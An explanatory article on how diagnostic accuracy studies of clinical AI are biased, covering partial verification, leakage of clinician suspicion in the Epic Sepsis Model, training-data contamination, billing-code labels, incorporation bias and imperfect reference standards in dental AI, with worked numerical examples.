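Suppose a hospital runs a detection AI on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the others. All 170 flagged patients get the definitive test, but only a random tenth of the remaining 830 do. On average, those 83 will include 2 of the 20 ill patients whom the AI missed and 81 of the 810 whom it correctly cleared.

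| | All 1,000 patients | Patients with the test | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ill | 80 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Flagged, not ill | 90 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Not flagged, ill | 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Not flagged, not ill | 810 | 81 | 10 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80/82 = 98% | | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 81/171 = 47% | | 90% |

Researchers who counted only the tested patients would report a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 47%. The sensitivity is too high because most of the patients the AI missed were never tested, so the count leaves them out. The specificity is too low because the count also leaves out most of the patients the AI correctly cleared but includes every false alarm.

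The correction is to weight each tested patient by one divided by their chance of getting the test. Flagged patients all had the test, so each counts once. The others had a one-in-ten chance, so each counts ten times, and this restores the original figures. The positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are ill) is 80/170, or 47%, with or without the weighting.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) gives a real example from a heart scan rather than an AI. Of the 2,688 patients scanned, only 471 had angiography, an invasive test that shows whether the heart's arteries are narrowed. Doctors sent 30% of patients with a positive scan for angiography, but only 3.5% of those with a negative scan. Among the 471, sensitivity was 97.5% and specificity was 14.4%. Weighting by scan result changed these to 81.9% and 59.2%.

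The corrected sensitivity depends on very few people. Only 44 patients with a negative scan had angiography, and five of them had narrowed arteries. The same formula would have given a sensitivity of about 88% with three such patients and 76% with seven. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed the same weakness in simulated data, where changing the number of missed cases from zero to four produced corrected c-statistics from 0.550 to 0.852. In the example of 1,000 patients, the random tenth would contain none of the 20 missed patients about one time in eight, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100%.

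Weighting also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had the definitive test resemble those who did not. This is doubtful if a doctor ordered angiography because a patient looked grey and breathless but did not record it. Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model in which the disease itself can influence who gets tested, and it gave a sensitivity of 71.2% and a specificity of 64.4%. Nobody can tell from the data whether these estimates or the weighted ones are right, because the number of untested patients who were ill is unknown.

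The bias arises even though the AI in a retrospective study had no part in deciding who got the test, because a reasonably good AI will mostly flag the patients who worried the doctors. In prostate cancer, for example, men with suspicious scans are more likely to have a biopsy. The protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study of AI for reading prostate scans, includes a plan to weight patients according to how often men with each radiologist's score had a biopsy. The antibiotic study has a version of this problem because only some patients have a usable culture.

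Planning which diagnoses to check is better than correcting for missing checks afterwards. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose that experts review the charts of every patient an algorithm flags and a random sample of the rest. Because the researchers draw the sample themselves, they know the sampling weights exactly and don't have to guess why doctors ordered a test. The team illustrated the method with an algorithm that finds recurrent breast cancer in the records of 3,336 patients, allowing for reviews of 125 to 175 unflagged charts. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* applies a similar design to screening for rheumatic heart disease. All children who screened positive and a random sample of those who screened negative had a full heart scan.

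A random sample isn't always possible. Doctors don't biopsy women with clear mammograms, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed may come to light only if researchers later check a cancer registry. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had linked women with clear screens to a registry. The other six counted only cancers that screening had found, which makes sensitivity too high. (The same review credits eleven of the 13 with including cancers that appeared between screens, which is hard to square with the lower count.)

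Sometimes the remaining patients get a weaker test instead of none. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether any sign of a clot appeared later. A small clot could dissolve unnoticed, and the study would then count the scan as a correct negative. The radiology guide says that using a weaker test for negatives can be expected to inflate both sensitivity and specificity, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* cautions that the error can go in either direction.

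### Information from after the decision

The hospital's researchers already withhold the culture result that came back after time zero, but other late information is harder to spot. A doctor might open an admission note at 9:00, choose the antibiotic at 9:20, and sign the note at 14:00 after adding what happened in between. If the researchers date the note by when it was opened, the AI receives those later additions too. They need to know when each piece of text was entered, or else they should leave the note out.

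The note may also state which treatment the doctor chose. If it ends with "start ceftriaxone", an AI can match the doctor perfectly by copying that line, even if the researchers have removed the drug chart. Concordance would then measure how well the AI reads the note. Searching the files for drug names before the test catches most cases, though an order to monitor a particular drug's blood level reveals the choice just as clearly.

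Later information can also influence the people who set the reference. A specialist who knows that a patient died of sepsis on Thursday will find signs of it in Tuesday's notes. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), which proposes tests for clinical AI, recommends showing reviewers only the records available at the time and mixing patients who later became ill with those who did not.

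The hardest kind of leakage to remove is the doctor's suspicion, which enters the record as soon as the doctor orders a test. Much of the history of the Epic Sepsis Model concerns this problem. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model had a c-statistic of 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model after their doctors had failed to treat them promptly.

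That last figure does not show whether the alerts came before or after doctors had noticed the sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which measures a substance that rises when tissues lack oxygen) as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The team then recalculated the model's performance with progressively earlier cut-offs.

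| Scores counted | C-statistic | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A c-statistic of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Becker's Hospital Review quoted one of the researchers, Jenna Wiens, who suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients.

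Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Earlier cut-offs leave the model with less data about each patient. They also leave fewer scores, which reduces the chance of a high one, and Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Some orders also don't imply suspicion, since 38% of the lactate tests came from order sets, which are bundles of tests that doctors request together. Still, hospitals bought the model for its early warnings, and the early scores at Michigan were not useful.

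The second version, released in 2022, did much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the c-statistic fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 across sites to 0.80–0.90. Among the patients this version correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Most alerts were still false, with a positive predictive value of 13% to 26%.

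A warning that comes before the formal onset of sepsis can still be too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many models use. Clinicians reading a case for a sepsis survey may suspect sepsis sooner than a tired doctor at night, so the real gap could be smaller. Researchers should at least report performance against both the Sepsis-3 time and the time when clinicians would have started treatment. They should also repeat the analysis using different signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis, as *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* proposes.

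Researchers can also introduce hindsight when they choose which scores to count. Tuttle and colleagues first followed the usual method, taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave a c-statistic of 0.86. But clinicians don't know in advance when sepsis will begin, so the team then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The average c-statistic was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

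The two methods measure different things, so some difference in their results is legitimate. Using the highest score from a whole stay should lower the model's measured performance, because it gives patients without sepsis more chances of a false alarm. But half of those patients left within five hours, which limited those chances. The gap was also smaller in a study by Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had adjusted the model to their own patients. They found c-statistics of 0.75 to 0.85 when they counted every score and looked twelve hours ahead. A hospital that wants to know how often its nurses will respond to a false alarm needs the hour-by-hour figure.

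### Test cases in the training data

An LLM's training data may also include the test cases (contamination). Published case reports are especially risky because they usually end with the diagnosis and the treatment. If an LLM has memorised a fifth of the test cases and gets 60% of the others right, it will score 68%. Researchers can check for contamination by comparing the LLM's scores on cases from before and after its training data ends. A clear drop on the newer cases suggests contamination, though those cases could simply be harder.

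Using a public dataset doesn't prove that a result is inflated. In *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to produce the diagnosis codes on patients' bills for 958 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. GPT-4.1 found about 18% of the detailed codes on its own and about 21% with a search tool. It would presumably have done better if it had memorised those bills. Using private files doesn't prevent inflated results if the company that sells the AI has trained it on them.

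### Missing values and billing codes

An empty field in a record often means that nobody ordered the test, and doctors tend to order tests when they are worried. A lactate result on file is therefore a warning sign, whatever its value. Kamran and colleagues found that the c-statistic of the first version of the Epic model dropped from 0.62 to 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The drop is more likely due to the other orders that accompany a culture, and to the patient's worsening condition, than to the culture's result, which takes days.

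An AI that relies on gaps in the records will score well at hospitals where doctors keep the same testing habits and less well elsewhere. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone at admission, having a result no longer distinguishes one patient from another. Filling the gaps with average values hides this problem, and deleting incomplete records brings back the selection problem. A study is more informative if it reports which values are missing and for whom, then retests the AI without any information about which tests doctors ordered. *CONTEXT-PCa* plans another useful check, repeating its main analyses on only the patients missing less than 20% of their clinical data.

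Billing codes are convenient labels because every hospital has them. Clerks or software assign them from an international list called ICD-10 after a patient leaves, so that the hospital gets paid. *Artificial Intelligence for Opioid Safety Surveillance from Clinical Text* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the codes identified only 56% of the opioid misuse cases that experts had confirmed in an emergency department. The share was 65% among patients who went home and 31% among those who were admitted.

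Labels like these can make a good AI look bad. If it found all 100 of 100 real cases, 44 would count as false alarms because the codes include only 56 of them. An AI that reproduced the clerks' omissions would get a perfect score. Codes also rarely record when an illness began, which matters for any model meant to give early warning. One of the Michigan researchers makes both complaints about Epic's own evaluation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, where he calls a definition of sepsis from billing codes alone "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful.

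Sarvari and colleagues put average coding accuracy at around 80%, yet used billed codes as the "ground truth" for their own product. Billed codes are a defensible reference for testing whether the product predicts what a hospital will bill, but the resulting score does not measure diagnostic accuracy. Where codes are the only practical label for a large study, researchers can have clinicians read a random sample of charts with and without the code, as in Tang and colleagues' design, and use the codes' error rates to correct the result.

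### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Good care can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early antibiotics, and an AI flags 80 of them at admission. The doctors, who cannot see its output, spot the most obvious cases and prevent sepsis in 40 patients, all of whom the AI had flagged. The records contain 60 cases of sepsis, 40 of which the AI flagged. Its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%, and 40 correct warnings count as false alarms. An AI trained on such records may also rate obviously ill patients as low risk, because doctors usually treat them in time.

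Once the AI is in use, its alerts can also change the outcome. The alerts in Wong and colleagues' study were live, so an alert that led to early treatment could have prevented sepsis and been counted as false. An alert could also have been wrongly counted as correct, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics as well as organ damage. A patient whose organs were failing for another reason would meet that definition if the alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. This is a form of incorporation bias, in which the AI's result helps to decide the reference. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their historical levels, so there is no sign of a large effect in either direction. But the sites had previously used alerts from the first version, so the historical rates are not those of hospitals without an AI.

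Silent deployment, as in Tuttle and colleagues' study, removes the AI's influence on care but not the doctors'. The researchers must therefore say which quantity they want to estimate (the estimand). It could be the patient's risk under the hospital's usual care, which records can show directly, or the risk if nobody intervened. The second is more useful for deciding whom to treat but much harder to estimate, because doctors treat the sickest patients first (confounding by indication).

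### Raw records and prepared summaries

Many studies of LLMs replace the hospital record with a neat paragraph, written by someone who has read the file and picked out the facts that matter. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this preparation helps. The 80 patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A team of heart specialists in Berlin had chosen open surgery for 24 and a replacement valve threaded in through a blood vessel for the other 56. The researchers asked nine LLMs to make the same choice, ten times for each patient.

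The LLMs received either the original reports or a short summary written by a member of the study team, with or without a digest of the European guideline. The original reports were two discharge letters and the results of three heart examinations. The LLMs did not receive the heart team's own report, which contained the decision.

With the original reports alone, kappa between the LLMs and the heart team ranged from −0.47 to 0.22. Some LLMs often failed to choose a treatment, and GPT-3.5 gave no clear answer in up to 54% of cases. Most heavily favoured the threaded valve, which would raise their raw agreement with the team because the team chose it for 70% of patients. With summaries and the guideline digest, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.63. The digest alone helped most of the LLMs little, which suggests that they had more trouble finding the facts than applying the rules. For example, PaLM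 2 recommended the threaded valve for a 56-year-old man at very low surgical risk after inventing frailty and an earlier heart operation.

The summaries followed the template that the heart team uses in its meetings, so they listed the facts that these specialists consider decisive, such as age, surgical risk scores and earlier operations. Once someone had extracted those facts, a simple flowchart based on the guideline agreed with the heart team about as well as the best LLMs did. When a study tests only on summaries, a doctor has therefore already done some of the work credited to the AI. Summaries can also lose information. When given the original reports, GPT-4 noticed a bulge in one woman's aorta that a scan report mentioned, and correctly recommended surgery.

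The low scores are weak evidence about current LLMs. The newest model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. It had the highest kappa on the original reports, 0.22, which rose to 0.40 with the guideline digest. The reports were in German, and the team extracted them from PDF files with text-recognition software, which may have added errors. The study also included only patients with sufficiently digitised files, 80 in total, so messier records might have produced worse results.

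If the antibiotic AI will read whole files in practice, the hospital's researchers should test it on whole files up to time zero. If staff will write summaries for it, the same kind of staff should write the test summaries without knowing which drug the doctor chose. The researchers should also report how long the summaries took to write. In Berlin, the study team wrote the summaries after the heart team had decided. Someone who knows the decision can easily slip into stressing the facts that support it.

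## What makes a reference standard valid

A study can use clean, complete records and still mislead if its reference standard is wrong. The problem is easiest to see in diagnosis, where there is a correct answer. For example, a patient either has bacteria in the blood or does not, even when no available test can settle it.

Alkhattab and Bokhary, who audited the references in dental AI studies, separate three properties that researchers often confuse. A reference is independent if the people who set it had no access to the AI's output or to the data the AI read. It is accurate if it is usually right about the patient. It has construct validity if it labels what the developers claim the AI detects. A reference can lack any one of these and still have the other two.

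Suppose a hospital tests an AI that flags bacteria in the blood, and its microbiologists confirm each case with a genetic test. If they look at the AI's alert before ruling on borderline results, the reference standard is not independent of the AI. Even if the test is accurate and detects the right thing, they will tend to interpret borderline results in line with the AI's alert.

As a reference standard for childhood tuberculosis, culture is weak only on accuracy. A laboratory can try to grow the bacteria from a child's sample without seeing the chest X-ray that an AI has read, and it is testing for tuberculosis itself. But culture misses children whose samples contain few bacteria, and Lu and Dendukuri (2026) note in *Using Directed Acyclic Graphs to Illustrate Common Biases in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* that no perfect test for the disease in children exists.

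### An accurate label for the wrong thing

A study whose reference lacks construct validity can still report excellent results. The best-known case concerns prediction rather than diagnosis. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments, meant for people with complex health needs. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

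The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Health systems spent about $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so a low predicted cost did not mean a low need for care.

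Obermeyer and colleagues then trained their own models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted cost and 26.7% in the model that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Anyone who had evaluated the original algorithm against the next year's costs would have missed the problem, because insurance claims record costs accurately and those costs are totaled without using the algorithm's score.

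Whether a label has construct validity depends on what the developers claim. Cost is a reasonable label for some purposes. The programme partly aimed to save money, and if the developers had claimed only to predict expense, cost would have been the right reference. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, since a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it.

### When the AI's result enters the reference

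Sepsis alerts can cause incorporation bias by prompting doctors to order cultures that help decide who counts as having sepsis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives another example, in which researchers tested how well X-rays and CT scans detect a failing shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. Their reference standard was the decision to operate again. Surgeons look at the scans before they decide, so a scan that wrongly suggests a failure can lead to an operation and then be counted as correct.

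The bias can also distort a comparison between two tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the reference standard included another test it was being compared with, such as C-reactive protein, which biased the comparison in that test's favor.

*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI program that reads X-rays of dogs and cats. The AI's own verdicts counted towards the reference standard. Eleven radiologists each read about half of the 50 cases, so a typical case had five or six human reports. The study counted a finding as abnormal if at least half of the case's observers, including the AI, had called it abnormal.

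Suppose five radiologists and the AI each vote on a finding, and the reference standard counts it as abnormal if at least three of the six call it abnormal. If exactly two of the radiologists call it abnormal, the AI's vote decides the result, so the AI is scored as correct whichever way it votes.

The AI's accuracy was 90.2%, second to the best radiologist's 91.0%. Calling every finding normal would have scored 84%. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary: Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, object that the comparison is circular, and they are right, because the AI had a vote in the reference standard used to score it. But each radiologist also had a vote on the cases they read, so the ranking is probably less distorted than the absolute figures. The researchers could have avoided the circularity by scoring each observer against the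 majority of the others. Even then, the study would not show who was right because, as Joslyn and colleagues point out, nobody checked the findings against surgery, pathology or the animals' later health.

Researchers can also introduce incorporation bias by rechecking only the disagreements, a method called discrepant analysis. Suppose an AI and a radiologist disagree on 100 of 1,000 scans, and a second radiologist settles those 100. The AI's score rises each time the second radiologist sides with it, and it can't fall because nobody rechecks the 900 agreements. Even if the second radiologist decided each case by tossing a coin, agreement would go up from 90% to about 95%. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites several papers on this bias.

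### Why blinding is not enough

To prevent incorporation bias, the people who set the reference must be blinded to the AI's output, and the output must not count in any vote. Blinding also stops a reader from searching a scan more carefully because the AI has flagged it. But it does not correct a reference that is sometimes wrong. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) lists this error as a separate kind of bias.

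Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reference has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors are independent of the AI's.

| | Reference positive | AI flags | Reference negative | AI flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ill patients | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| 900 healthy patients | 90 | 9 | 810 | 81 |
| All 1,000 | 170 | 81 | 830 | 99 |

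A study using this reference would report a sensitivity of 81/170, or 48%, for an AI that really finds 90% of ill patients. More than half of the people the reference labels ill are healthy, and the AI correctly clears most of them, but the study would count those results as missed cases. The reported specificity would be 88%.

Correlated errors usually push the result the other way. They arise when the AI and the reference use the same information and therefore misdiagnose the same patients. If the AI in the example made exactly the same mistakes as the reference, its true sensitivity would be 80%, but the study would report 100% for both sensitivity and specificity. In real studies the two effects mix. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a mathematical analysis that found the reported sensitivity can be too high or too low, depending on how common the disease is, how accurate both tests are and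 how strongly their errors are correlated.

Blinding doesn't remove correlated errors. Lu and Dendukuri give the example of GeneXpert, a rapid genetic test for tuberculosis, scored against culture. Even if two laboratories ran the tests without communicating, both tests would tend to miss children with few bacteria in their samples. GeneXpert's sensitivity would look too high because many of the cases it missed would count as healthy.

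The remedy is a reference based on information the AI does not have. For an AI that reads microscope slides, Yousef and colleagues suggest adding molecular tests or the patient's later course to the opinions of pathologists, who read the same slides.

### The audit of dental AI

Alkhattab and Bokhary looked for such references in studies of apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root that destroys the surrounding bone. Dentists usually check for it with a periapical radiograph, a small X-ray image on which lost bone appears as a dark patch. Lesions often leave no visible patch, especially if they are small or lie within spongy bone. In one series of cadaver jaws, a single digital radiograph showed only 27% of the lesions that researchers found by examining the tissue, while cone-beam CT (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan, showed 89%. In a study of living patients,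 the radiograph showed 55% of lesions, but the reference there was CBCT, which itself misses some.

The audit covers 44 studies of AI systems that look for the disease. The AI read two-dimensional radiographs in 33 of them and CBCT scans in 11.

| Reference standard | AI read radiographs | AI read CBCT |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading of the same image | 23 | 10 |
| CBCT scan | 5 | 0 |
| Tissue under the microscope | 1 | 0 |
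| Later outcome of treatment | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed sources | 1 | 1 |
| Impossible to tell | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 11 |

In 34 of the 44 studies (77%), the reference was either a reading of the same image or impossible to determine. Eight had an independent reference, but two of these used the outcome of treatment three or nine years later, which tests a forecast rather than detection. The other six tested detection against an independent reference.

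None of the papers describes the AI's own output entering the labels, so the audit did not find incorporation bias. The main problem is correlated errors, because the AI and the human reader both miss a lesion that doesn't show on the radiograph.

The human labels are also inconsistent. In the largest blinded comparison the audit cites, two specialists read 1,717 radiographs and disagreed on 22% of the teeth, with a kappa of 0.56. Only 17 of the 44 AI studies reported how well their labellers agreed. Better agreement would not be enough to make the labels valid, because two careful readers can both see nothing on a radiograph of a diseased tooth.

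The 77% figure comes from these 44 studies and may not hold for the whole field. Alkhattab and Bokhary capped the number of search results, registered no protocol, and screened and coded the studies only once, with help from an LLM. But they checked every classification of a reference against the sentence in the paper that supported it. Five of the studies shared authors or a labelling platform, so they are not fully independent evidence.

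Some researchers defend using reference labels taken from the same image the AI reads. Deslandes and colleagues, writing about endometriosis, think an expert's reading can suit an AI whose job is to interpret that kind of image, though they warn that the AI will learn the expert's mistakes. Alkhattab and Bokhary accept such a label if researchers claim only to detect dark patches visible on a radiograph, but they object to calling this detection of apical periodontitis.

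The change of wording matters because some dark patches have other causes, such as cysts and tumours. In one series of 1,611 lesions, 5.6% did not come from an infected or dying tooth. In a series of 236 surgical biopsies, the share was 42.4%, probably because surgeons tend to biopsy unusual-looking lesions. A CBCT scan finds more lesions but often cannot show what caused them, so it improves accuracy but does not solve the problem of construct validity.

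### One product, two references

Two studies of a dental AI called Diagnocat suggest how much the choice of reference can affect measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis on Two-Dimensional Radiographs* (Issa, Jaber and colleagues, 2023) compared the AI with a radiology expert and a trainee who read the same radiographs, and reported a sensitivity of 92.3%. *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* (Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, 2025) compared it with CBCT scans, which two root canal specialists had read without seeing the radiograph results, and reported a sensitivity of 47.9%.

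These studies differ in more than their reference. The 92.3% is 12 of 13 diseased teeth, from 20 clear radiographs at a Polish university, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 99%. The 47.9% is 58 of 121 diseased teeth from London, nearly all of them from a sample of molars, whose roots are harder to see. The software may also have changed between the studies.

Results on panoramic radiographs, which show both jaws at once, are similarly hard to compare. In Szabó, Orhan and colleagues (2025), *Deep Learning-Based Periapical Lesion Detection on Panoramic Radiographs*, Diagnocat detected 77.9% of lesions, but the study included only clearly visible lesions. It detected 33.3% in Kazimierczak, Wajer and colleagues (2024), *Periapical Lesions in Panoramic Radiography and CBCT Imaging*, which used CBCT as the reference.

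Allihaibi and colleagues' counts allow a fairer comparison because two other specialists read the same radiographs as the AI without seeing its results or the CBCT scans.

| | Specialists saw a lesion | AI flagged | Specialists saw none | AI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion on CBCT (121 teeth) | 79 | 57 | 42 | 1 |
| No lesion on CBCT (218 teeth) | 5 | 0 | 213 | 10 |
| All 339 teeth | 84 | 57 | 255 | 11 |

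The AI's sensitivity is 68% (57/84) when scored against the specialists' reading of the radiographs and 48% (58/121) when scored against CBCT. The AI, the radiographs and the teeth are the same in both comparisons, so the choice of reference alone accounts for the 20-point difference. This is much smaller than the 44-point difference between the two published results.

The counts also show that the AI and the specialists tended to miss the same lesions. The AI flagged 72% of the lesions that the specialists saw on the radiographs, but only one of the 42 that they missed. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, it would have found about 20 of the 42. Everyone was properly blinded, but this did not reduce the problem.

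### From agreement to sensitivity

When a study has only the reader's labels, its authors can still ask what the reported figures would imply about the disease. Among teeth that really are diseased, the reader found some lesions and missed the rest. The AI's true sensitivity is therefore the sum of two parts:

- the share of lesions that the reader found, multiplied by the share of those that the AI flags;
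- the share of lesions that the reader missed, multiplied by the share of those that the AI flags.

This is exact, but a study without an independent reference cannot measure how often the AI flags real lesions in either group. Alkhattab and Bokhary fill the gaps with numbers that such a study does report. For lesions the reader found, they use the AI's sensitivity against the reader's labels, Se(AI). For lesions the reader missed, they use the AI's false alarm rate against those labels, 1 − Sp(AI). With Se(reader) as the reader's own sensitivity to the disease, this gives:

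True sensitivity = Se(AI) × Se(reader) + (1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Se(reader))

The calculation uses 0.90 for Se(AI), which is typical of the audited studies, 0.98 for Sp(AI), from a review that pooled earlier results, and 0.27 for Se(reader), from the cadaver jaws. Of 1,000 diseased teeth, the reader finds 270, and the AI flags 90% of those, or 243. The reader misses 730, and the AI flags 2% of those, or about 15. An AI with a reported sensitivity of 90% would therefore find about 258 of the 1,000 diseased teeth, or 26%. If the reader's sensitivity is instead 55%, the figure from living patients, the AI would find about 50%.

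The formula assumes that, among teeth the reader labelled healthy, the AI flags those that are actually diseased as often as those that are not. It assumes the same among teeth the reader labelled diseased. An AI that imitated human labels would behave roughly like this, but nobody has shown that any particular product does.

In the London data, Diagnocat's sensitivity measured against CBCT was 0.48, close to the formula's prediction with the specialists as the readers, which is 0.68 × 0.65 + 0.04 × 0.35, or about 0.46. Diagnocat flagged slightly more of the lesions the specialists found than the formula assumes, and slightly fewer of the lesions they missed, so the two errors partly cancelled out. This result comes from one product on one set of teeth, so it is weak evidence about others.

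If an AI missed every lesion that the reader missed, its true sensitivity in the worked example would fall from 26% to 24%. If it found many of those lesions, its sensitivity could be well above 26%. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which measurements of image texture distinguished healthy bone from lesions that readers could not see on a radiograph. An AI trained on CBCT-confirmed cases might therefore learn to find some of these lesions. Suppose the 1,000 diseased teeth are among 10,000 teeth in total and the reader raises no false alarms. The reader then labels 9,730 teeth healthy, and the AI flags 2% of them, or about 195. If all 195 had lesions, the AI's true sensitivity would be 44%, and the study would have counted 195 correct findings as false alarms.

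Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*. Their AI read CBCT scans of 177 teeth, and they scored it against both CBCT and a human reading of ordinary radiographs. Against the radiographs, it appeared to produce 32 false positives, and its specificity was 71%. CBCT showed lesions in 27 of those 32 teeth, and against that reference the specificity was 93%. The higher figure also has a weakness, because the specialists who set the CBCT reference read the same scans as the AI.

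### Correcting for an imperfect reference

Statisticians have worked on imperfect references for decades. If researchers know the reference's sensitivity and specificity exactly, and its errors are unrelated to the AI's, they can calculate the AI's true accuracy, as *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) explains. The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows how. The reference labels 170 people ill, and with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% this can happen only if 100 are truly ill. The AI flags 180 people in total, 81 of whom the reference also labels ill. Writing Se for the AI's sensitivity and F for its false alarm rate:

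100 × Se + 900 × F = 180

80 × Se + 90 × F = 81

The solution is Se = 0.90 and F = 0.10, which are the true values. In practice, researchers rarely know the reference's accuracy so precisely. If the errors are correlated, the method gives a wrong answer with no sign of a problem.

A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. The usual rule is to call a patient ill if any test is positive, which works only if the tests produce very few false positives. Under this rule, two tests with unrelated errors, each with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, together catch 91% of ill patients, but their combined specificity drops to about 90%. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the composite labels 91 of them ill, along with about 88 healthy people. Requiring both tests to be positive almost eliminates the false positives but finds only 49 of the 100 ill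 patients, so that rule is suitable only if each test misses very few cases.

Combining tests helps less when they miss the same patients. For example, adding GeneXpert to culture would not help much with children who have few bacteria in their samples. The composite also has to exclude the AI's output, or incorporation bias returns. For endometriosis, Deslandes and colleagues propose combining MRI, ultrasound, surgery, laboratory findings and symptoms, and expect the resulting labels to contain many errors. If the AI reads the same MRI scans, its errors will also be correlated with errors in the MRI part of the composite.

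Latent class models treat the patient's true condition as unknown, rather than setting it by a fixed rule, and estimate it together with the accuracy of every test. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of patients with each pattern must add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: how common the disease is, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares.

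Standard latent class analysis assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated among patients with the same true condition. If two tests tend to be wrong on the same patients, the model counts their agreement as evidence that both are right. Lu and Dendukuri point out that the estimate of GeneXpert's sensitivity therefore remains too high even when the analysis allows for errors in culture. Researchers can add terms for shared errors, but three tests then leave more unknowns than the data can determine, so they also need another test or outside information.

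The readings given to a latent class model also determine which condition it estimates. If researchers give it an AI's reading and two dentists' readings of the same radiographs, the three readings will mostly agree about lesions that show on the image, and the model will estimate how well each reader detects those lesions. A diseased tooth that looks healthy on the radiograph will usually get three negative readings, and the model will classify it as healthy.

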